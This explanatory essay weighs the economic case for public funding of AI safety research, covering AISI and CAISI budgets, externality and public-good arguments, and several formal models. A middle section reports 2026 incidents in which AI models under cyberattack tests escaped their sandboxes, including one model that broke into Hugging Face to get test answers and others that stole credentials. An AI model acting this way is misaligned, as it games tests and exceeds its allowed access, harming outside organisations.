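# The case for and against public funding of AI safety research and institutions

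## What does public money for AI safety buy, and what would justify it?

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Much of it is done by frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Charitable foundations pay for a good part of the rest, and since 2023 governments have paid for some too. The UK founded an AI Safety Institute that year, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and funds outside research. The United States followed with its own institute, whose successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. CAISI was recently renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation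 and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), though NIST's budget papers from earlier in the year use the older name.

People disagree about whether taxpayers should fund AI safety research and institutions. AI companies are rich and have their own reasons to want models that behave safely. Supporters of public funding reply that most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company, that safety knowledge helps firms that never paid for it, and that someone other than the developer should check the models. Opponents answer that governments are slow, cannot match industry pay, and give in to political pressure.

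### Research, testing and institutions

Research money buys knowledge in the form of methods, software and papers that outlast the grant. AISI's Challenge Fund is a small example. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, it has £5 million to give out in grants of up to £200,000 for work on problems such as preventing misuse and keeping critical systems from failing. That is enough for twenty-five projects at the maximum grant.

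Evaluation capacity means the staff, computing power and access that let a government test a model for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour or weak safeguards. Each test produces findings about one model, which go out of date when the next model appears, so this funding has to continue in a way that a research grant does not. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, AISI tests the most powerful models before their release. Flaws it found appear in the system cards (technical documents published alongside a new model) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, found no flaw credited to CAISI in those cards. That is weak evidence about CAISI's testing, since developers decide what goes into a system card, and Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* counts more than forty CAISI evaluations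 of frontier models.

Testing methods also become outdated. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision), told the Associated Press that earlier tests checked only the end result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass such a test despite making a serious mistake along the way.

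A standing institution has its own staff, premises and contacts before anyone knows what the next problem will be. One example is the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab. It will receive £100 million to apply AI to the detection and surveillance of biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same Budget put £40 million into a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

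The reason for having an institution is permanence, which money alone does not secure. No statute defines CAISI's purpose, though a House bill would write the centre into law. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, one of them within days of appointment, and the Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that the centre needs the resources to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", because the experts it wants can easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

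### How much governments spend

In October 2025 the UK science department, DSIT, allocated AISI £240 million for the spending period that ends in 2029/30 (*£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*). That is £60 million a year over four years, though the newspaper Mint puts the annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million but did not say which years it covers. If AISI spends it over the same four years, its budget will rise by half, to about £90 million a year.

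Headlines gave a much larger number. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the whole package at around £600 million, and the trade body techUK, counting again after the Budget, reached more than £700 million. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists £415 million of that for AI security: the £120 million for AISI, £165 million for biosecurity (including the new lab), £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Only the AISI money goes mainly to researching and testing AI models. The other £295 million buys defences against disease and cyberattack, often with AI as the tool. Those defences may well reduce the damage that misused AI can do, but £600 million overstates British spending on AI safety research by a factor of about five.

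CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, FedScoop reports. Congress set that amount as a ceiling. It told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*. Transformer counts about $15 million by including half of a $10 million federal loan that CAISI will spend over two years. This explains why Transformer reports that the UK's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press reports eight times.

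The 2027 figure is not settled. The administration asked for an increase from $11 million to $28 million according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), or to $27 million according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), which also lists 34 new staff posts for NIST's AI work. The difference seems to be just under $1 million of routine adjustments. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations that promote "frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", so not all of CAISI's funding would go to safety. The House bill would provide $20 million a year. As of 12 November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had not yet taken up the draft of the Senate's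 version.

Before either institute existed, the US government funded related work through ordinary science grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates how much of this went to "trustworthy AI" at the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science. The estimate is based on 100 grant abstracts drawn at random for each year from 2018 to 2022, out of roughly 1,000 a year, and sorted by hand. The report concludes that about 10–15% of the AI money from the foundation's computing directorate went to trustworthy AI. Robustness, the category that included safety, received about 6%, and interpretability (working out why a model gives the answers it does) about 2%. The rest went to fairness and privacy, which AI safety research in the sense above mostly leaves aside. The report advises treating these numbers cautiously. Many of the 100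 abstracts sampled each year were unrelated to AI, so a 2% share may reflect only one or two grants.

Private spending is harder still to pin down. The 2025 entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funders, total roughly $550 million, of which $400 million came from Coefficient Giving. Its compiler describes many of the numbers as best guesses and warns that some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The scenario model in *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from $220 million for the same year, using a "strict" definition of the field. Although 2025 is over, these two amateur estimates of its spending differ by a factor of two and a half.

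There is an estimate of how many safety staff the companies employ, but no figure for what they spend on safety. The columnist Parmy Olson asked the data firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, a little over 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but declined to supply a better one, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the column as it ran in Mint. Anthropic added that safety work runs through all its key teams, which, if true, makes that work nearly impossible to count from outside.

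The table sets the sums side by side, with sterling at the Reuters rate of about 75p to the dollar.

| Money | Sum | Rough yearly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 settlement | £240m over four years | $80m | DSIT |
| AISI, October 2026 addition | £120m | $40m, if over four years | HM Treasury |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10m | $10m | FedScoop |
| All US federal AI research | $3.3bn a year | $3.3bn | Atlantic Council |
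| AI safety philanthropy, 2025 | two estimates | $220m or $550m | PierreChuzeville; *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| The same, expected for 2026 | one estimate | $1.8bn | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, last year | over $12bn | over $12bn | Reuters |

### The economic vocabulary

None of these sums is too small or too large in itself. To judge them one needs a few ideas from economics.

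An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. For example, a wood stove heats its owner's house but sends smoke to the neighbours. If the stove is worth £100 a winter to its owner and the smoke costs three neighbours £50 each, the owner lights it and the street as a whole is £50 worse off.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. One walker's use of a street lamp leaves no less light for the next, and charging passers-by is impractical. Everyone who wants the lamp therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to buy it.

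Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows something important that the other side cannot check. For example, the seller of a used car may know that the gearbox slips. Because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, they offer a middling price for all of them, and owners of good cars stop selling.

Each of these can lead to market failure, in which private choices leave people collectively worse off than they could be. For example, if every crew fishing a shared bay catches as much as it can, the stock collapses and they all earn less than if they had all held back. A high price or a business decision that somebody dislikes is not a market failure.

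Government failure, the public counterpart of market failure, occurs when a government action misses its aim because of poor information, political pressure or capture by an interest group. For example, a council might resurface the street whose residents complain most and leave the potholes in the road past the school.

### Four conditions for spending public money

Public spending on AI safety is justified if it meets four conditions.

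1. Private spending falls short of the amount that would serve everyone, outsiders included.
2. The shortfall has a named cause, such as an externality or an information asymmetry.
3. Public money treats that cause better than a rule, legal liability or a charge on the companies would.
4. The gain exceeds the full cost. That cost includes the harm done by raising the tax, any private money that the public money merely replaces, and the mistakes the agency can be expected to make.

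"Private" in the first condition covers charity as well as business. If philanthropic giving triples in a year, as the bulletin expects, a shortfall that existed in 2025 may be smaller or gone in 2026, at least for the kinds of work foundations like to fund. A low share of safety staff does not establish a shortfall either, since nobody has shown that 3% is too low.

Some of the conditions can hold without the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a thorough safety test of a new model costs £10 million. It would save the developer £6 million in repairs and embarrassment, and would be worth £30 million to everybody else. The developer skips the test, so the world loses a net benefit of £26 million. The first condition holds, and so does the second, because the cause is an externality.

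Suppose the government runs the test itself, and each pound raised costs the economy £1.20 because taxes discourage some work and investment. Suppose also that the agency finds half of the problems, because it has poorer access than the developer's own staff. The gain is then £18 million and the cost £12 million, so the country is £6 million better off and the fourth condition also holds.

The third may not. The government could instead order the developer to do the test, at a cost of £10 million plus £2 million for inspectors. If the developer complies in good faith, the net gain is £24 million, and public funding was the wrong choice even though it was better than doing nothing. But if nobody yet knows how to specify a good test, the developer could meet the letter of the rule with one that finds a quarter of the problems. The rule would then produce £9 million in benefits at a cost of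 £12 million, and public funding would be the better choice. So the choice between paying and regulating depends a great deal on whether anyone can specify the test, which is a question about the science of evaluation more than about economics.

Governments sometimes cite the average return on public research instead of showing that the fourth condition is met. DSIT reports that every £1 of public research spending returns £8 in net economic benefits over the long term and draws in a further £2 of private investment. That is an average across all the research the state funds, including cancer drugs and quantum computers. Safety research produces its benefits largely by preventing accidents, and there is no obvious reason to expect its return to be near the average, above it or below it.

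### Demsetz's objection

Showing that the market fails satisfies the first two conditions but not the other two. The economist Harold Demsetz made the classic statement of this point in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), a reply to Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued in 1962 that private firms spend too little on research because it is risky and because other people can use the results without paying. He concluded that government, or some other body that does not depend on profit, should finance it. Demsetz objected to the step from underspending to government finance, which he called the "nirvana approach". The analyst compares the real market with an ideal, finds a gap, and assumes that government would close it. Demsetz thought the useful comparison was between arrangements that could actually exist, all of them flawed.

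In the invented case, the ideal is worth £26 million, the unaided market is worth nothing, and the real agency is worth £6 million. Someone who follows the nirvana approach credits public spending with the full £26 million, which overstates its value more than fourfold and overlooks the rule that might have done better.

The objection is a reason to look for evidence about the particular agency and the particular alternative, but it does not show that governments do worse than markets. It applies equally to opponents of public funding, who should not compare a real agency's faults with an ideal market. In CAISI's case, the public option is an office that stopped publishing its assessments of models in 2026. The private option is outside evaluation firms, but developers can limit those firms' access and, as the Associated Press observes, disregard their findings.

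## Why might AI companies spend too little on safety?

A company that pays for only part of the damage it might cause has a reason to spend less on preventing that damage than society as a whole would want. This is the externality argument, which can be stated exactly with a few symbols.

### The developer's sum and everyone's

Suppose a developer spends s dollars on safety. The chance of a serious accident, p(s), falls as s rises. An accident causes H dollars of harm. The developer bears a share k of that harm, through damages, repairs and lost business, and other people bear the rest.

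Suppose a developer spends s on safety, the chance of an accident is then p(s), and the developer bears a fraction k of the resulting harm H. Its expected cost is s + p(s)kH. Spending more on safety benefits the developer as long as each extra dollar cuts its expected losses by more than a dollar, so it stops where −p′(s)kH = 1. (Here p′(s) is the change in the chance of an accident for each extra dollar, which is negative.) Society as a whole bears all of the harm, so its expected cost is s + p(s)H, and the best level of spending for society is where −p′(s)H = 1. The two conditions differ only by k, so if k is less than 1, the developer spends too little.

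As an invented example, suppose the probability of an accident is p(s) = 0.01 × exp(−s/$100m), where s is the developer's safety spending. The risk is 1% with no spending, and each $100 million removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. Suppose also that an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear 20%. The developer's own expected costs, including safety spending, are lowest when 2 × exp(−s/$100m) = 1, which gives s = $100m × ln 2, or about $69 million. Expected costs for everyone together are lowest when 10 × exp(−s/$100m) = 1, which gives about $230 million.

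| | Where the developer stops | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $69m | $230m |
| Chance of an accident | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm | $500m | $100m |
| Spending plus expected harm | $569m | $330m |

A developer that raised its safety spending to $230 million would be $81 million worse off, while outsiders would be $320 million better off. A developer could therefore choose to spend less without being reckless or miscalculating its own costs and benefits.

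The gap between the two spending levels is $100m × ln(1/k), or about $161 million. As long as the developer spends something, the gap doesn't depend on the size of the harm or the 1% starting risk. So people who strongly disagree about how bad an AI accident could be might still agree on the shortfall, if they agree on k and on how fast spending reduces the risk.

The weak spot in this argument is its assumption about how fast spending reduces the risk. The example uses a curve chosen for convenience, and nobody has measured the real one for any developer. If the same reduction took $10 billion rather than $100 million, the first dollar would prevent only ten cents of harm, and the best amount to spend, counting harm to everyone, would be zero. The company would still impose an externality, but it would not be spending too little on safety.

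### Why the developer's share can be small

The law is the main way that companies come to bear the harm they cause to strangers, but it has gaps. One is that a company can pay only what it has. A developer with $20 billion to lose bears at most a fifth of a $100 billion harm, which is one way to arrive at the k of 0.2 above. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Harm beyond what the developer can pay has no effect on its decision. If the accident would do $200 billion of damage, the developer still stands to lose $20 billion and still spends $69 million, while the best total rises to about $300 million. So the deterrent is weakest for the largest accidents. It is also weaker for a start-up than for a developer like Google DeepMind, whose parent company has far more to lose.

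The other gap is that victims must find the culprit and prove fault. If they succeed half the time, the developer's expected bill halves, k falls to 0.1, and the developer in the example spends nothing on safety. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Weil explains why fault is hard to prove under ordinary negligence law. A plaintiff must show what reasonable care in training and containing a frontier model consists of, but developers themselves cannot verify that a model behaves as intended, and the defendant holds most of the evidence. Weil proposes strict liability (which makes the developer pay however careful it was) and compulsory insurance, both of which would raise k.

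The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, adds that responsibility is spread among those who develop a model, build applications on it, deploy it and use it. It also points to diffuse or delayed harms. A flaw that costs two million people $50 each does $100 million of damage, but hardly any of the victims has a reason to hire a lawyer. These problems do not reduce k to zero. Courts have barely begun to rule on AI agents, and *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself calls liability for them an open legal question.

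### Who paid for the 2026 test incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards turned down. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026), the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test.

Hugging Face had to clean up after the breach itself. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, sifted a log of more than 17,000 events and urged its users to replace their own access tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reports that it also went to law enforcement and brought in outside specialists. When it disclosed the breach, it had found no sign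 that the intruder had reached customers' data.

Hugging Face, the victim, reconstructed the attack without identifying the model behind it, and learned who was responsible because OpenAI volunteered the information. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI itself took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. If OpenAI had kept quiet, it might well have borne none of the cost.

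OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, sets out. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but an error in the set-up, which involved an outside testing partner, had left them connected to the internet. In the worst case a model took credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a harmful software package that a model had published ran on 15 real systems, and the model went on to enter a security firm's infrastructure. A third model broke into an organisation's online application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. In August the company found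 a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges. Meta, too, said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

AI incidents have affected public bodies too. An OpenAI product got into an Australian government system. According to Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, an internal Anthropic research agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, the police treated it as spam, and Anthropic told the governments concerned only months later.

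These are clear cases of an externality, though the known damage was modest. Weil describes the harm to Hugging Face as non-catastrophic and something a court could compensate. It is less clear that they are also cases of underspending. Weil, who wants tougher liability, concedes that OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless. The breaches at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's four victims also happened during safety work, in tests meant to find out how dangerous the models were. The formula above treats safety spending as a single number that only lowers risk. But testing a model for dangerous abilities lowers the risk after release and adds some during the test, so more spending on tests without more spending on containment could have made things worse.

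The companies have since borne some of the cost. Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue. But by October a Californian nonprofit had sued OpenAI over the breach, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible harm to consumers, and California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* The White House also ordered the leading developers to disclose any such incidents and help repair the damage, Kahn reports. So k was larger in the autumn than in July, although none of these steps had yet led to a payment to a victim.

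### What competition adds

Safety work also takes time, which a rival can use to its advantage. If each dollar spent on safety delays a release enough to lose a dollar of profit to a competitor, the developer stops spending where −p′(s)kH = 2. In the example, that happens at s = 0, so the careful developer's safety spending falls from $69 million to nothing.

When one AI developer delays a product to work on safety, most of the profit it loses goes to competitors, so the total benefit to everyone barely changes. Customers are worse off, however, because they wait longer for the product. If every developer accepted the same delay, none would fall behind the others. But each would still gain by releasing sooner than the rest, so the delay will not happen unless something holds them all to it.

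Bengio and colleagues make this argument cautiously. They write that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that delaying a model for more testing risks losing customers to less careful firms. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar pressure. Some companies have adopted measures that could restrain the race. Twelve published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, but these measures are nearly all voluntary. Evidence on whether they last is limited, and one study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that companies had kept earlier promises unevenly. This evidence supports the claim that the pressure exists, but doesn't measure how much it reduces safety spending.

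### Tsoy's supply chain

Competition can also raise safety spending. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a single provider sells access to its language model to several competing businesses. In the running example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot cuts their costs, but it occasionally makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, that damage the agency's reputation or lead to fines. In the basic version, the provider bears none of these losses directly.

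The provider first decides how much safety data to collect and train on. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the access fee, decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally decides how much to sell. An agency's cost per unit sold is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the accident cost that training can remove, and β is how quickly data removes it. N is the effective amount of safety data, which is the agency's own data plus the provider's data raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1, because general data helps less with a particular business's problems.

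Each agency has a target for N and adds just enough data to reach it. If the provider does more, the agencies do less, but the total never falls.

Tsoy compares the outcome with two benchmarks, industry profit (the combined profit of the provider and all the agencies) and market welfare (industry profit plus what consumers gain from their purchases). The agencies overinvest relative to industry profit because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, and those sales are a gain to the agency but not to the industry. With three agencies, a similarity of 0.8 between their products (on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas put each agency's target 53% above the level that would maximise industry profit. Relative to market welfare, the agencies overinvest only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2, where m is the number of agencies and γ the similarity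 of their products. The three agencies in this example only just meet that condition, and their target is within 1% of the level that would maximise market welfare. More competition is not always better, since extra rivals shrink each agency's profit and so reduce how much safety is worth paying for.

It is the provider that may underinvest, on either benchmark. It profits from a safer model only by charging more for access, and bargaining leaves it with a fraction of the gain. If that fraction and ρ are both a half and the agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise joint profit, as long as the agencies are still adding data of their own. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to collect more, but each bargains alone. The chatbots are no less safe as a result, because the agencies make up the difference, but money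 is wasted when several agencies each gather data that the provider could have gathered once for all of them. Where the provider's data alone sets the level of safety, its underinvestment does make the product less safe.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the agencies are identical, the chatbot is not good enough to drive any of them out of business, and extra safety data never makes it less useful. Tsoy argues that having several providers would change the fees but not the investment. A more serious limitation is that the model covers only everyday errors that become rarer with more data, and leaves out catastrophes. Market welfare also excludes the harm that accidents do to consumers. An appendix adds this harm, and surprisingly, the best level of safety spending can then fall, because less safety training makes the product more expensive, so fewer people buy it and there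 are fewer accidents. Neither version counts harm to third parties.

So Tsoy's agencies spend plenty because the accidents in the model hurt the business that has them, which means their k, as used above, is close to 1. Another appendix supports this reading. If the law moves an existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the fees change but investment doesn't, because the provider passes the bill on. But new liability raises safety spending where training can prevent the accidents. Safety spending therefore depends on how much of the harm the supply chain bears, and much less on which company in it receives the bill.

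### Harms that customers notice and harms that fall on strangers

Besides facing lawsuits, a developer that causes an accident can lose customers, its reputation and years of sales, as well as researchers who dislike what it is doing and leave for a rival. These losses give it more reason to spend on safety. If the $100 billion accident also costs the developer $30 billion in future business, its stake rises from $20 billion to $50 billion and it spends about $161 million, which closes more than half of the gap. Executives seem to expect such losses. Kahn cites an Axios report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately been planning for the public and political backlash to a catastrophe. There are no public figures for the companies' safety budgets, so it is hard to tell whether the prospect of such losses affects their spending.

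Customers differ in how much they care about safety. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS that draws on dozens of interviews, distinguishes four markets. Business and government customers tend to be cautious, which gives developers that depend on them a commercial reason to be safe. Consumers often cannot judge how safe a product is, and some of the risk falls on other people. The fourth market is the developer's own use of its models, where outsiders see little and governments find the risks hard to manage. The paper presents these as tendencies and does not measure them. If it is right, underspending on safety depends partly on which AI markets turn out to be profitable, and a developer could become safer or less safe by changing its customers.

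The incentive also varies with the harm.

| Harm | Who suffers | What the buyer has reason to want |
|---|---|---|
| A company's chatbot gives its customers bad advice | The company and its customers | A safer model, and will pay for it |
| A consumer app has a flaw that users cannot see | The users | A safer model, but cannot tell which one is safer |
| A model under test breaks into another company | That company and its users | There is no buyer |
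| A user makes fake intimate images of someone | The person depicted | The harmful feature itself |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a power grid | The public | Most buyers are indifferent, and the criminal wants weak safeguards |

Market discipline works well for the first row and less well for the rows below it. In the last two rows, a developer that improves its safeguards may lose a sale. The incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere belong to the third row, and they also fall in the part of the business that CNAS finds hardest for outsiders to see. The argument from customers and reputation is therefore a good answer to the claim that AI companies neglect safety in general, but a poor answer to the narrower claim that they underspend on protecting people who are not their customers.

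### From a shortfall to a subsidy

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* that competition leads companies to neglect research into making AI reliable. It calls this a market failure and concludes that Congress should fund the research. The externality argument supports the diagnosis but addresses only the first two of the four conditions for spending public money, so Demsetz's objection applies in full. Tsoy's model also leaves open whether public funding is the right remedy, because minimum standards, fines and subsidies all raise safety investment in it, and only the subsidies need extra public funds.

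In the worked example, the simplest kind of subsidy can fail to reduce the risk. Suppose the government buys $69 million of safety work for the developer, as good as the developer's own. The developer would have stopped at that level of safety anyway, so it spends nothing, and taxpayers cover its costs while the chance of an accident stays at 0.5%. To lower the chance to 0.1%, the government must pay the full $230 million, which an enforceable rule could have made the developer pay.

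The warning no longer applies when the developer bears a very small share of the harm. If k is 0.1 or less, the developer in the example spends nothing on safety by itself, so the first public dollar replaces no private money and prevents about $10 of harm.

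## Is AI safety research a public good?

The public-good argument concerns the help a developer gives to others, rather than the harm covered by the externality argument. When one company works out how to test a model for dangerous abilities, its rivals, its customers and governments can all use the method without paying for it. The company therefore has less reason to do the work than the group as a whole does. Economists made this argument about scientific research in general around 1960, and many calls for public funding of AI safety research still rely on it.

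### What Nelson and Arrow argued

In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson argued that basic research, which aims to understand something rather than make a particular product, often proves useful in many fields at once. A firm can profit only from the uses that fall within its own business. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) retells one of Nelson's examples. Du Pont let the chemist Wallace Carothers explore a new class of long molecules with no product in mind, because it expected to benefit from any breakthrough in chemistry. The work led to nylon. A firm with a single product would have had less reason to take the risk.

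In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow explained why selling the knowledge does not solve the problem. A discovery may be expensive to make but costs almost nothing to share, so society benefits most when everyone can use it free. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) quotes Thomas Jefferson: "he who lights his taper at mine receives light without darkening me." But a free discovery earns nothing for whoever paid for it. If the discoverer charges, some people who could have used it go without, and the first buyer can pass it on. Buyers also cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay.

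Research is also risky, and Arrow saw little hope of insuring it, because a researcher who gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but only imperfectly. Arrow expected firms to neglect basic research most, because it is mainly an input to other people's research and its value is very hard to guess.

Suppose a tool for finding hidden flaws in AI models costs $50 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million. Together they would save $100 million, but no developer would save enough to justify paying for the tool alone, and each would prefer that the others pay for it.

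In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson stood by most of the 1959 paper but withdrew some of its assumptions. Nelson had assumed that nobody could patent a scientific finding, but by 2006 American law allowed patents on a good deal of science, including isolated genes. The Supreme Court narrowed this in 2013 by ruling that isolating a natural gene does not make it patentable. Even so, owners can keep others from using some knowledge more easily than the classic argument implies, which hinders the researchers they exclude. Nelson had also assumed that basic researchers have little interest in practical uses, whereas much basic research starts from a practical problem. Most AI safety research does too, which makes it hard to say in advance which of it a company would pay for.

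### When one company's gain is enough

Some public goods get supplied without public funding. As Knowledge Problem's *Should the Government Fund Scientific Research?* points out, someone whose own gain exceeds the cost will pay, even if others ride free. If the tool would save one of the five developers $60 million, that developer will build it and the other four will get it for free.

Even if a company builds the tool, it may stop improving it too soon. Suppose another $10 million would make the tool work on every type of model, and this improvement is worth $4 million to the company that built it and $15 million to each of the four other companies. The company won't spend the money, so the five together miss out on a net gain of $54 million. The useful question about any kind of safety research is therefore what a company would leave undone and how much that work would be worth to others.

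Akcigit and colleagues tried to measure this for research in general. They fitted a model of the economy to patent citations and 13,708 yearly records of French firms from 2000 to 2006. As Nelson had predicted, firms active in more industries put a larger share of their research money into basic research. Even so, 68% of the spillovers from basic research into other industries brought no return to the firms that had paid for it. Competition also pushed firms into doing too much applied research, and a flat subsidy for all research made that excess worse. The best policy in the model paid 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research, and it remained worthwhile until firms mislabelled about half of their projects.

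These figures depend on the model, and the data are far older than today's AI industry. Still, the figures give a reason to doubt that it makes sense to subsidise "safety research" as a single category, since it includes both work that firms neglect and work that they may overdo.

### Sorting what safety research produces

The outputs of safety research meet the two tests for a public good to very different degrees.

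| Output | Does use by one leave less for others? | Can the owner shut out non-payers? | Can a company earn back the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test method | No, unless developers train on the test | No | Rarely |
| Interpretability tool | No | Only by keeping it secret | Partly, by improving its own models |
| Training method that makes a model follow instructions | No | For a while | Yes, through sales |
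| Safeguard built for one product | Little of it is of use to others | Yes | Yes, where customers or courts care |
| Threat finding that is dangerous to publish | No, but an attacker's use harms everyone | Yes, by secrecy | Hardly, as it has few safe buyers |

Test methods come closest to the textbook case of a public good. The National Academies observe that technical standards gain economic value only when their owners disclose them and others also use them, and that each user benefits more as more people adopt them. If only one company runs a test, buyers cannot use it to compare the safety of that company's models with another's.

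Openness also lets outside researchers find a test's faults. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark (a standard scored test) that asks a model whether records of an AI agent's behaviour are unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. Its official score is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Anyone who uses the benchmark can now use this correction for free, and nobody will pay the researchers for it.

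Interpretability tools are harder to classify as public goods, because they are useful only to people with access to a model's internals. If a company publishes a tool but keeps its models closed, outsiders can use the tool only on other developers' models, while rivals get the full benefit by using it on their own. A company that expects this may keep the tool private and use it to fix its own products, leaving everyone else to repeat the work.

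Safeguards for one product are mostly private goods. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores entirely because the providers' filters blocked the harmful requests before they reached the models. One company's filter does not protect another company's users. Companies may still spend too little on such filters, but that would be because some of the harm falls on outsiders, and the remedies for that include liability and regulation.

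Threat findings fit Arrow's analysis worst. If a researcher discovers how to get a model's help with making a pathogen, free distribution, the ideal for ordinary knowledge, would give attackers the method. The buyer's paradox is also most severe here, since describing the finding well enough to sell it gives it away. The model's developer is the obvious customer, but it may prefer that the research had not been done.

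### Training from human feedback

Training from human feedback is a line of safety research that has already gone from idea to product. People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns from those choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback took its modern form in a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Several of them worked on AI safety at OpenAI, then a non-profit, or at Google's DeepMind, and they wanted a way to give a system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Five years later, OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) uses it as the main example of safety research that needs no special support, because firms have refined it extensively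 and it remains central to their best systems. Firms had a commercial reason to fund this work, since a model that follows instructions better is easier to sell.

The case is evidence against any claim that companies neglect safety research as such, but weaker evidence that they would have funded the exploratory stage. In 2017 there was no chatbot to improve, and the money came from a non-profit and a subsidiary of one of the world's richest companies. Commercial spending followed once the method clearly worked.

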